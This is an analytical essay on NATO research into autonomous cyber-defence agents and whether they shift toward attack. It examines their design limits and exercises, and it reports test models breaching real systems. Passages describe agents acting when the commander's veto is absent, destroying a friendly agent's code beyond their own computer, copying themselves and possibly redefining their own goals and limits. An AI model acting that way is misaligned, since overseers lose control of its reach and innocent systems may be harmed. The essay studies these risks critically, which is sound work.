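# NATO research on autonomous cyber-defence agents and whether they lead to attack

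## Why NATO researchers proposed autonomous cyber defenders

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that monitors the computers it protects for malicious software (malware) and acts against it without waiting for a person's approval. Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group, IST-152, designed such a program for military vehicles, ships, aircraft and weapons, and called it the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). Lawyers and engineers were already discussing in 2013 whether agents built for defence end up attacking other people's computers, and the question applies to an AICA because it may destroy software as well as detect it.

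### The group and its standing

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory led the group. Its main product is the design document by Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, revised in September 2019. A reference architecture is a general plan that describes a system's parts and how they connect, so that builders in different countries can produce versions that work together. Ten of the document's eleven authors came from Kott's laboratory, the French defence company Thales, universities in Rome, Brno and Warsaw, an engineering school in Bordeaux, a US cybersecurity information centre and a small Italian firm. The eleventh, Mauno Pihelgas, worked at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn and co-wrote the chapter on why anyone would want an AICA.

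His name on the document does not mean that the centre endorsed it, still less NATO. The alliance accredited the CCDCOE in 2008, but member states sponsor it, and the centre describes itself in its *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings* (2013) as outside NATO's command structure and budget.

IST-152 had a closer but still limited tie to the alliance. It was a research task group of the NATO Science and Technology Organization, whose *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) explains how such groups work. At least four nations must back a proposal, a technical committee and then the organisation's board must approve it unanimously, and the group may run for three years at most. The nations pay for their own experts. At the end the group delivers a report, and sometimes a demonstration or a field trial. It cannot buy software, give a commander an order or set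 alliance policy. In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) claimed only that their work "may" give member nations a starting point for purchases. Even the *NATO Chief Scientist Research Report*, by Granak, Reding and colleagues, states that its findings do not represent the official position of NATO or of any government.

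### The argument from cut communications

Kott's group assumed from the outset that enemy malware will get into military systems. They cited a 2018 US government audit that found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all major weapons programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017. In their worked example, an army vehicle is parked for routine maintenance, and someone has already loaded malware onto the maintenance equipment. When the mechanics plug the equipment in, the malware spreads to the vehicle's management computer and starts searching for the battle management system, which carries the crew's tasks and reports the vehicle's status.

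In an office, sensors would send evidence of malware to a central security team, and analysts would remove it remotely. A vehicle in combat may have no link to such a team, because the enemy is jamming its radio or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew can't do the analysts' job either, since they are unlikely to have the skill and will be busy with other tasks, and an unmanned aircraft has no crew. Software already on board must therefore find the malware and destroy or degrade it, mostly without human help.

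Théron and colleagues also argued that military systems in battle need a response at machine speed, and that human decisions are too slow. Théron and Kott (2019) broadened this argument in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, citing the spread of autonomous weapons, networks too complex for people to supervise, and future malware that will choose its own targets.

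The arguments from jamming and speed support different amounts of autonomy. If jamming is the problem, the agent needs to act alone only until the link returns and a person can take over again. Restoring the link does not help much if people are too slow to respond to an attack. The group used both arguments, often in the same paragraph, but a reader can accept the first without accepting the second.

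Theron and colleagues wanted autonomous agents for weapons, communications, the automated systems that run a ship or vehicle, and command systems deployed in combat. They left office systems and peacetime command systems to conventional monitoring centres.

Even there, the case rests on assumptions that could fail: that the enemy is technically capable, that the link is down at the moments that matter, that the platform has computing power to spare, and that a mistaken agent would do less harm than the malware. Kott and his co-authors conceded that an AICA might break a friendly computer or delete important data, but answered that a commander must weigh this against the death and destruction an enemy could cause. The result depends on how often the agent is wrong, which has to be tested.

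Some of the strongest doubts about the agents came from the group's own workshop, held in Prague in October 2017. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, reported that vehicles and other mobile platforms would lack the power, space and processing capacity for advanced agents. Agents that relied on a network to share work or receive orders would also be badly impaired when it failed. Participants left open whether agents were worth the extra training, new procedures and certification in systems that must decide quickly or accurately over unreliable links, a setting close to the one for which the group proposed them.

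In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), Kott wrote that such agents would "by necessity" probably become the primary cyber fighters of future battlefields. Military need does not make the technology feasible, and in 2019 Théron and Kott still called the architecture "very preliminary" and expected everyday military use to be 10 to 15 years away. Their forecast predates the recent rapid gains in AI agents' cyber abilities, so it is a poor guide to what developers can build in 2026.

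### What the terms mean

The group uses "agent" to mean software that observes its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. In the example of the infected vehicle, one agent sits on the vehicle's management computer, detects the malware's scanning and alerts the agents on the vehicle's other computers. A command node is a human or automated control point that can direct an agent while communications work. In the example, it could be a headquarters server that receives the alert and sends back queries. Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how the agent may take destructive action. A rule might allow it to delete an infected file on its own computer but forbid it to touch any other machine.

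Active defence is a looser term. It covers measures that hinder, deceive or identify an intruder, such as a fake password file that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. Some authors also include aggressive measures outside the victim's own network, as Robert Dewar of the University of Glasgow did in NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2014). The US Department of Defense's 2011 definition, quoted in the same volume, covers detecting and stopping malicious activity before it affects the department's networks, and does not mention striking back. IST-152 describes its agents as "active", but the word alone does not establish which of these measures they may take.

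A counter-attack responds to an intrusion by trying to disable or damage a computer outside the defender's network, such as the foreign server that sends the malware its instructions. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* calls automatic responses that take effect in other states "hack-backs" and describes them as harder to keep lawful than planned offensive operations. Theron and colleagues, however, used "counter-attack plan" to mean a plan for destroying malware inside friendly systems, so the phrase is not evidence that they wanted agents to strike outside those systems.

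### Offence was on the agenda in Tallinn

In June 2013, three years before IST-152 began work, the CCDCOE devoted its annual conference to automation in cyber conflict. The conference volume carries a notice that its contents are its contributors' own opinions, but the foreword by the programme chairs, Gabriel Jakobson and Rain Ottis, openly called for a move beyond guarding the network's edge to "active cyber defense and offensive actions". Jakobson and Ottis expected automated decision-making to be central to both.

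Alessandro Guarino, of the Italian firm StudioAG, wrote in *Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence* that public debate had concentrated on defence, but that an offensive stance, or at least an active defence, was probably preferable in cyber warfare. He set six conditions for a true agent. It must belong to a particular environment, sense and act on that environment, pursue a goal, and keep operating over time. It must also hold an internal model of its world, with some measure of how well it is doing, and be able to learn, possibly to the point of changing its own goals. Stuxnet, the most advanced cyber weapon then known, did not qualify because it had no map of the network it was running on, could not learn, and selected targets by criteria its programmers had fixed beforehand.

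An agent that met all six conditions could scout an enemy network, find its weak points, write code to exploit them and plan a route inside. A swarm of such agents could share what they found without a central server for the defender to shut down. Attackers would need less intelligence before they began, so attack would become more attractive, and Guarino feared something like an arms race. He also saw that commanders would be tempted to give agents "free rein" over targets of opportunity, and that an agent's makers might not know in advance which system it would hit. He called the subject "highly speculative", and the paper contains no experiment. The agents he described would attack using the same general abilities (sensing, modelling, planning and learning) that IST-152 later wanted for defence.

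That resemblance is easy to overrate because Guarino and the AICA designers both drew on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence. The textbook's model of an agent fits almost any program that pursues a goal.

The theme of the following year's conference was active defence, and Caitríona Heinl, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, examined how agents might contribute to it. She argued that fixed automation could not keep up with changing malware and that agents could help most in the early phases of an intrusion, when a compromise may take minutes but go undiscovered for months. She classified the possible responses as detection, deception or "attack termination", using a framework from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Attack termination includes cutting an infected computer's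 connection to its controller, which defenders can do within their own network. It also includes seizing remote computers or flooding the attacker's machines with traffic, so an agent instructed only to terminate attacks could do these too.

Heinl adopted Guarino's account of offensive agents and shared his worry about control. Agents might misread a situation or an order, lose contact, or form unwanted coalitions. She cited computer experts who warned that automated retaliation carried "too high a risk" of hitting an innocent party. One safeguard she gathered from earlier writers was to make an agent destroy itself when it loses contact with its controllers. IST-152 could not adopt that safeguard because its main reason for building an agent was to have one that keeps working when contact fails.

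Guarino then joined the NATO work. His position paper for the Prague workshop, *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, presented his ideas as a continuation of the research he had begun in 2013. He described an agent that could write exploits as it went and plan a path to its assigned objective, "offensive or defensive". He added that nobody would deploy one without some means of controlling it. Two years later he co-wrote the AICA document with ten others. So one contributor came to the defensive project from studying offence, but it does not follow that the other ten adopted his offensive uses. The agent they jointly described has a narrower job, fighting malware on friendly machines.

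### What "drift into offence" can mean

People who say that defensive agents drift into offence may mean any of several things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

One claim is that an agent's actions come to extend beyond the machines it defends. For example, an agent installed to clean a vehicle's computers might begin to interfere with a server elsewhere or, in the extreme case, counter-attack. The design in the AICA document is evidence against this claim, because Kott and colleagues allowed destructive action only on the computer where the agent resides. Proving the claim would require finding an agent that affected somebody else's machine, or orders for one to do so.

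Defensive agents could also lead to attack through reuse, even if the agents themselves never change their behaviour. Engineers could use the same methods of planning, learning and concealment to build a second agent that targets an enemy network. Guarino's position paper treats this as ordinary engineering, and governments have begun to ask for both kinds of agent. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, report that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own, for "network defense and disruption". The pledge shows that one government wants the technology for both purposes, but not that anyone has turned a defensive agent into a weapon.

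The remaining claim is that people no longer have the time or the means to decide. In his paper for the 2013 Tallinn conference, Jody Prescott of the West Point Center for the Rule of Law wrote that commanders facing decision cycles of a fraction of a second would be strongly tempted to reduce their own role. He added that the line between defensive and offensive measures might blur as both grew more sophisticated.

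Humans can lose the decision even when the agent's reach does not widen. An AICA that deletes software the driver needs, without consulting anyone, has made a serious decision without a human, though it never left the vehicle. Reach can also widen while humans still decide, as when a team of officers deliberates for a week and then orders a counter-attack on a foreign server. Of the three kinds of drift, IST-152 knowingly accepted only the loss of human decision. Its designers required that a command node be able to observe, direct and modify the agent, but acknowledged that this would often be impossible in the conditions they had in mind.

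## How the agent decides and what it is allowed to do

The AICA document divides the agent's work into five functions: identifying the state of the world from sensor data, planning and choosing actions, carrying them out, collaborating with other agents, and learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey of software agents that learn by trial and error, still presents this scheme as a reference design.

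### From a changed file to an action

Suppose a vehicle is in combat and malware has altered one of its system files. The agent's sensing function gathers data about the agent, the computer it defends and the surrounding network. A routine check shows that the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, has changed, which means the contents have changed. The agent also picks up a type of radio transmission it has no record of.

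The next function compares these data with a record of how the vehicle's machines normally behave, and labels files and processes as friend or foe. It can miss things. In one version of the infected-vehicle example, the malware spreads to the radio system. The agent notices the connection but gets no sign that the break-in has succeeded, so all its later plans wrongly treat the radio system as suspect rather than compromised.

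In their chapter on planning, Benoît LeBlanc and Krzysztof Rzadca give the agent two functions for looking ahead. The function f_a takes a state of the world and returns the actions that are feasible in it. For the vehicle with the altered file, f_a might return three actions: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The function f_w takes a state and an action and returns the states that could follow, possibly with a probability for each. In their example, shutting down the radio leads to a state in which the vehicle is still fighting, the file is still altered and a weapon system has malfunctioned.

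The agent then applies f_a to each predicted state, f_w to each resulting action, and so on. This produces a branching tree in which each path is a possible plan. The tree soon becomes too large to search. If every state offers 3 actions and every action has 2 possible outcomes, each state leads to 6 others, which makes 36 states after two steps and 7,776 after five. In general, *a* actions with *w* outcomes each give (*a* × *w*)^*d* states after *d* steps. According to the document's chapter on learning, a practical agent is expected to have thousands of possible actions. With 1,000 actions and 2 outcomes each, looking two steps ahead produces 4 million states.

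LeBlanc and Rzadca accepted that the agent would probably have to prune the tree, but did not say which branches it should drop. They also suggested using a neural network to predict future states directly. Pruning saves time because the agent examines fewer consequences, but it may miss harmful ones.

To select an action, the agent compares the predicted states with its goals, such as keeping data intact, protecting the crew and completing the mission. It weighs each plan's likely effectiveness, speed and risk. The agent can wait for more plans if the vehicle is parked, but in combat it takes one of the first that the planner produces. In the group's example of an urgent choice, the agent takes the mild step of restoring the altered file from a backup. But nothing in the design makes the planner produce its safest plans first, and the agent considers the fewest alternatives when a mistake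 could do the most harm. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) also allows the agent to skip this reasoning when time is short and follow simple if-then rules.

The agent carries out the chosen plan with a system administrator's privileges and watches the effects. If an action causes a serious security problem that the agent cannot correct, the agent consults other agents, the command node or a person about changing the plan.

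Finally, the agent learns from experience. In one version, it stores each episode as a series of actions and observations, with a score for the resulting state. Before acting again, it looks for an old episode that began with the actions it has just taken. It repeats the remaining actions if that episode's score is high enough, for example 0.83 when the minimum is 0.75. Kott and Guarino, who wrote the chapter describing this method, called it highly simplified and did not say what the agent should do when an old episode matches only partly. In practice most matches would be partial, and an agent that deleted a file successfully last week might delete a different file today without good reason.

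### The limits and the passages that loosen them

Kott and colleagues allowed the agent to take destructive action only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. It could copy itself only from one friendly computer to another, in exceptional, well-specified conditions of military necessity. When communications permit, a command node can redirect the agent and update its software.

An agent that obeyed the own-computer limit could not delete anything on an enemy's server. But the limit is inexact, because the group also allowed builders to spread one agent's parts over several devices, and "the computer where the agent resides" could then mean any of them. The limit appears among the document's opening assumptions, but the list of requirements that follows mentions only rules of engagement. The document does not assign any component of the architecture to enforce the limit.

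In the report on their 2017 workshop, Kott and colleagues described an agent's risk in terms of its impact (the harm it could do) and its reach (the systems it could affect). They warned builders to be cautious about assuming that software boundaries would limit an agent's reach on a network, citing Stuxnet, which had one intended target but spread to the outside world.

Control by the command node is weaker still. In one of the AICA document's examples, an agent asks the node whether to delete a suspicious application. If no answer comes, the agent decides for itself. An enemy who jams the radio therefore also removes the commander's veto. Stealth can have the same effect. Malware may notice when an agent reads its sensors, so the designers recommended that a hidden agent read them only when necessary. They admitted that this might cut the agent off from outside orders.

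The workshop report describes a similar process, in which the agent asks a human when its own methods give no acceptable answer, but skips that step if it has no link or no time. If its remaining methods also fail, it falls back on behaviour its operators chose before the mission. That could mean doing nothing or acting on weaker evidence than the agent would normally require.

The chapter on carrying out actions, by Fabio De Gaspari, Luigi Mancini and Agostino Panico, contains the passage that comes closest to permitting offence. They wanted the agent to be capable of "annoyance, attribution, and, under some circumstances, even attack". They did not name the circumstances or the target. The actions they listed are redirecting network ports, setting up fake files and services, identifying the attacker and building a covert communication channel. None of these plainly attacks anyone, and in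 the same passage they say the purpose of active defence is to slow the intruder down.

"Attack" here may mean only attacking malware on friendly machines. Another chapter uses "offensive" in roughly that sense, for actions that depend on labelling files and processes on the defended system. This reading is more likely because a strike on the intruder's computer would break the own-computer limit. But the document does not define the word, and a developer who wanted to build in a counter-attack could cite it. Its list of example actions also includes planting a file with a "poison pill", again without explanation. If such a file harmed whoever stole and opened it, the damage would occur on the thief's computer.

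An appendix on deception gives a clearer case of an effect outside the defended network. Jinpeng Wei, Ehab Al-Shaer and Mohammed Noraden Alsaleh imagined malware that uses a victim's computer to mine bitcoin for the attacker through a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many computers. The defender finds the attacker's account name in the malware and floods the pool with wrong results under that name until the pool bans the account. This deletes nothing on anyone else's computer, so it might not breach the own-computer limit, but it sends false data to an uninvolved company to harm the attacker. The editors presented the proposed deception system as a special case of an AICA.

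The agent may also be able to change its own goals. Guarino's 2013 definition of a true agent included that possibility, and in their chapter he and Kott call it an open question how far an AICA should have this ability. They suggested building legal and ethical guidelines into this part of the agent. They also described several ways to handle learning during a mission, from switching it off to letting the agent's goals and policies change as it fights. The document's list of research challenges includes the "self-definition of goals on the battlefield".

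Théron and Kott defined an agent's goals as the rules that set both its mission and the limits of its action, so an agent that can rewrite its goals may be able to rewrite its limits. They also wanted agents to adapt their own code and rules to new threats. Nobody in the group proposed that an agent should alter its rules of engagement, but the design does not prevent it.

### Twenty-eight seconds

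The AICA document reprints a scenario from a paper by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*. In it, three friendly agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each guard one device, such as an Android phone. Red-35 is enemy malware on Blue-17's device.

| Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 enters the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
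| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no reply, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both receive the message |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives, and Blue-17 judges it invalid |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself to Blue-23's device |

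The timings in the table are made up to illustrate the order of events and, according to the paper, do not represent the speed of any real hardware or software. The table therefore does not show that a human would have only 28 seconds to decide.

For the first 12 seconds Blue-17 stays within its limits. It acts on its own device, and because it is unsure about Red-35, it isolates the malware in a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch the intruder. At 28 seconds it crosses the own-computer limit, because Blue-23 runs on another device. The copying is easier to defend, because it goes from one friendly machine to another and software on the receiving device checks Blue-17's credentials before accepting the copy. In the timeline, Blue-17 neutralises Blue-23 before the copy arrives, so the removal cannot be justified as a local action by the new copy, which would have been within the limit.

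Blue-23 belongs to Blue-17's own side, so this is not a counter-attack. The agent's destructive reach has grown, but only within the friendly network.

Blue-17 also acts on thin evidence. When the reply fails a signature check, the paper says that Blue-23 "may be compromised". In the next step Blue-17 "has discovered" that it is, though nothing has happened in between. A message damaged in transit could fail the same check, and in this scenario the enemy is disrupting communications. Blue-17 does not try the command node again before it acts.

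The AICA document also describes agents handling a similar problem without touching each other's machines. One agent warns another about a malicious service running on both their computers. The second agent can stop the service at once, finish its current task first, ask for something in return or ignore the warning. This works only if the second agent is still trustworthy, and in the Blue-17 example that is in doubt.

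An appendix on security and trust, by Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini, gives Blue-17 some support. If an agent lost contact, they wanted it to monitor how other agents behave, investigate a suspicious device and delete the malware, and they did not limit this to the agent's own computer. They also described how an enemy might introduce agents with false identities or use a captured agent to mislead the rest. Their main safeguard is a security chip that checks an agent's software when the device starts, but they conceded that it cannot detect an attack on a program already running. An enemy might also corrupt a healthy agent's messages so that its neighbours distrust and destroy it.

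De Lucia and colleagues were more worried about the agent copying itself. They mentioned the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988, and suggested that an agent should need approval from several other devices before it copies itself. That rule would have stopped Blue-17 from doing so, because it had received no valid replies. They also proposed that an agent should delete itself if it detects that it is outside its intended network, though this would happen only after it had escaped. They also did not want Blue-17 to learn from experience that asking the command node is a waste of time.

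### Testing the argument from enemy harm

The group defends these risks by arguing that the enemy could do more harm if the agent did nothing. This is reasonable, but the agent can sometimes do more harm than the enemy would have done.

Suppose that shutting down a radio causes 20 units of harm, that malware left alone causes 100, and that the shutdown always stops the malware. The agent should shut down the radio if the chance that its alarm is genuine exceeds 20%. Now suppose that 100 of every 100,000 events on the network are hostile, and that the detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Per 100,000 events, it will raise 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones. Only 9% of its alarms are genuine, so the agent should leave the radio on. If the malware would cause 1,000 units of harm instead, the threshold falls to 2% and the agent should shut down the radio.

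These numbers are invented. A commander would need real ones, and the group had none. De Lucia and colleagues recognised that a false alarm could block a message essential to the mission. They said that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident before it acts, but did not specify how confident.

The agent's mistakes can also kill people. In the group's planning example, shutting down a radio during combat is followed by a weapon malfunction. Théron and Kott added that countering a single enemy move may provoke retaliation, so the possible harm from acting includes the enemy's response. The comparison counts only harm to the commander's own side, so it could not justify damaging an outsider's computer.

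*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing AICA designs do not formally restrict the steps an agent may take while investigating, so an agent facing ambiguous evidence could shut down the services it is meant to protect. The paper promotes a rival design, but its objection applies to the 2019 architecture, which does not specify how plans are pruned.

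Some of the group's other ideas would reduce the risk however likely it is. Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar wrote an appendix on how an agent's purpose affects its capabilities, though they do not compare defensive with offensive purposes. They suggest that humans should have the final say over lethal decisions, or that builders should physically separate weapons from any system the agent can reach. Physical separation is stronger than a written rule because it would work even if the agent malfunctioned. But if the computing elements an AICA protects include a weapon's controls, separation would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the AICA be able to influence all of those elements. For critical systems, Thomas and Drašar suggest running three different versions of the agent and letting the majority choose each action, though a small vehicle might not have enough computing power.

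By 2023 Kott was calling the argument based on enemy harm "not fully comforting". He repeated that the agent should be limited to its own computer, and compared an AICA to a robot that must be given a chain saw. But he thought human intervention during a fight would probably make things worse, just as a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car may cause a crash. He preferred that people shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training data and tests, and later adjust its goals and constraints without interrupting its work.

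The comparison with a car fits Blue-17's response to Red-35, where delay could do harm, better than it fits the destruction of Blue-23. Blue-17 had cut off Red-35's communications 16 seconds earlier, and it could have ignored Blue-23's messages while it tried again to reach the command node. If Blue-23 really was compromised, waiting would have left the malware active on that device. Still, a designer could let the agent act freely on its own computer and require a person's approval for destructive action on any other. Kott accepted that safety might, in exceptional cases, require an agent to contact a human controller, but he did not say which cases.

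## What prototypes and military exercises have shown

In 2021 an international working group built a first version of the AICA, called AICAproto21. Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study A*, reported that the agent could respond to signs of an attack with a defensive action. They tested it on few scenarios because they had worked mostly on the framework that holds the agent's parts together. They left knowledge representation and automated reasoning for later.

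An agent needs those missing parts to work out that shutting down a radio might disable a weapon, or to compare a mild plan with a drastic one. Without them, AICAproto21 could not be used to test whether an AICA would plan ways around the rule that limits destructive action to its own computer.

The builders assembled the prototype from open-source programs, each in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The agent was quick to build and easy to scale up, but the builders had trouble making it work with varied outside systems. They also expected that running several containers at once would burden a drone or a weapons platform, a concern raised at the Prague workshop in 2017. A single program written from scratch might be lighter, but they left open whether that would justify the work.

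### Six teams and a power grid

In November 2022, researchers from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, took an AICA prototype to Cyber Coalition, NATO's main cyber-defence exercise. According to Argonne, six teams in different countries each set up computer systems and a simulated power grid for an imaginary military base, then tried to keep them running while attacking one another. If the power failed for more than ten minutes, critical systems could go offline. No team had seen the scenario or the networks beforehand.

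In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) gave the prototype to three randomly chosen teams out of six. They measured how long systems stayed up and collected the teams' own reports.

All six teams kept their grids online, with or without the agent, so that result is no evidence that the agent helped. Even a clear difference in uptime would have been weak evidence with so few teams. There are 20 ways to pick three teams out of six, so a useless agent would have landed with the three best teams one time in 20. The self-reports are also weak evidence, because every team knew whether it had the agent.

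The experiment tested whether the agent helped its operators. The software collected data, mapped how attack patterns, network traffic and target systems were related, and advised people on what to do next. Blakely and colleagues listed automated responses among the things to improve, so the prototype may have been able to take a few actions on its own. Uptime and self-reports could not show whether it would stay within the own-computer limit, and an agent that mostly gives advice has few chances to exceed that limit.

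The exercise has some bearing on whether people reuse defensive agents for attack. Each team had orders to stop the others from succeeding, and Argonne National Laboratory credits the agent with helping its users understand their attackers. A team could use that knowledge to counterattack, though Argonne does not report that any team did.

### From one computer to a nation's network

Two later NATO research groups, IST-162 and IST-196, moved from agents on single computers to agents for protected core networking, in which nations join their military networks into a shared core that carries everyone's traffic. Users connect from "coloured clouds", which are networks outside the core whose members share a security level.

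*Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* (2023) describes two kinds of agent for such a network. One works inside a single nation's segment of the core, where it can act on the physical links and data routing. The other works in a coloured cloud and acts on programs and the connections between them. The paper presents a design and a threat analysis. The two groups were still planning a virtual laboratory for experiments.

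The analysis covers misuses of the agents as well as uses. In this layout, an enemy who captured or deceived an agent in the core could misuse it to block a route that several allies depend on. The agent would cut off computers on which it had never run, without leaving the place where its builders had put it. Limiting each agent to its own computer would do little to prevent this, because a router carries other people's traffic. The edge of a nation's segment would be a more useful boundary, but an agent that stayed within it could still disrupt traffic from allies.

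### Crossed Swords, where attack is part of the training

The CCDCOE's annual Crossed Swords exercise trains people to attack as well as defend. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) describes 240 participants from around 40 nations practising "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations" in a simulated conflict. The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, called for a "wartime mentality" and strong offensive capabilities. Any attack by an AI agent at Crossed Swords is therefore probably one that its operators intended as part of the training.

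In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky describe a first experiment with language models at the 2025 exercise, which they directed. They ran freely available models on their own small server and supplied the scenario, NATO's planning directive and its doctrine for cyberspace operations. When a planner asked a question, the software looked up relevant passages and passed them to the model. The trainees planned first without AI and then with it.

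Dall and Hladky claimed that results which would have taken "multiple hours" to compile now took seconds, but they published no timings. The planners also already knew the scenario by the time they used the models, which favoured the models. The seconds cover only the writing of an answer, and Dall and Hladky added that an expert must still check it for errors and gaps, which could easily take longer.

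The models in this experiment answered planners' questions and did not operate on a network. Dall and Hladky kept a human in the loop, but they also saw a chance to find steps that software could take over to speed up decisions. Prescott had described this pressure for speed in Tallinn in 2013.

A better comparison comes from Locked Shields 2025, a defensive exercise that the CCDCOE also runs. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 human teams that had all worked from the same scenario and orders. The comparison covered what to defend first and how to allocate resources. Sarjakivi concluded that AI could speed up planning significantly but that people still needed to work alongside it.

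At Crossed Swords 2026, participants moved from planning aids to agents. *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations between 2 and 6 November. They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. Suciu (2026), in *Учения у границ России*, the Russian translation of an article in the US magazine *The National Interest*, reports that the agents ran in a local environment under human control. The roughly 250 participants had both offensive and defensive tasks. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, writes that the agents were used in the offensive part of the training.

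It is unclear whether "human control" meant that a person approved every command or only that a person watched and could stop the agent. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, mentions an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. But Zorz, Fox and Lion, and Suciu all omit what the agents attacked or defended and which steps needed approval. The exercise is therefore poor evidence on whether people are giving up the decision to act.

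This exercise is stronger evidence of reuse, because it teaches attack and people there built agents with Daybreak, which OpenAI offers to defenders. But defensive and offensive uses already overlapped. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists validating vulnerabilities as a defensive job, and the usual way to prove that a weakness is real is to exploit it.

NATO uses these models defensively, as far as OpenAI describes it. The NATO Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to them to help protect allied networks, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month. This figure counts the text that goes into and comes out of the models, so it indicates heavy use but not how freely the models act. An agent that reread a long log at every step would use a huge number of tokens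 without changing anything.

ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, used AI models from several companies to review 27 software projects. According to Zorz, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, whereas only 9% of the alarms in the invented example of the radio were genuine. But the European result gives little idea of how well an agent would do in combat. The reviewers were examining source code, where flaws are common and a person has time to check each one, while an agent in combat has to pick out a rare attack from many harmless events.

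### Agents on live networks

US Army Cyber Command is already using agents outside exercises. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the command's Task Force Lexington, formed in April 2026, has planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. People check the agents' work, retrain them, and have gradually let them into the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

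Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". Lawrence doesn't report how many tasks they have done, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is. An agent that strayed on 1% of its tasks would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 300 without straying. Eubank also intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails" as the agents learn, and a clean record under tight limits is weak evidence of how they would behave under looser ones.

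So people are deliberately widening the limits on these agents, but only inside the Army's own network. A more direct sign that the agents could be reused for attack is that one of the first jobs the task force chose for them was exploitation analyst, which in US military cyber units normally means finding ways into a target's network. The same skill helps defenders find weaknesses in their own networks, and Lawrence describes no operation against an outside target.

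British officials have been more cautious about what agents can do for defenders. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can find out whether an exploit works by trying it, which suits an AI agent well. As *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) explains in summarising the post, a defender needs things an agent cannot grant, including money to replace an old server, a time when systems can stop for repairs, and approval for a firewall change that might break something.

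Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches.

The argument applies better to an office than to a vehicle in combat. A commander can settle many of the political questions before a mission by writing rules of engagement, although this means accepting in advance that the agent may shut down something important. If Chismon is right that agents are more useful for attack than for defence, a government that has paid for them will also be tempted to attack with them, but this is not evidence that any government has done so.

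The NCSC is planning defensive agents all the same. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national system that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, "red" and "blue" agents would do this work together and might not need a human to intervene. In security, red teams play the attacker and blue teams the defender, so Cyber Shield would include agents that are skilled at attack but directed at British systems.

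### Test models that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

These incidents happened in tests of attack skills, where the testers had instructed the models to break into computers and the models broke into the wrong ones. No defensive agent turned to attack, so the incidents do not support the claim that defence leads to offence. They are still relevant to limiting which computers an agent can reach.

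A rule that confines an agent to certain machines works only if the agent correctly identifies where it is running. The self-deletion that De Lucia and colleagues proposed has the same weakness, since an agent that mistook a real network for part of a simulation would not delete itself.

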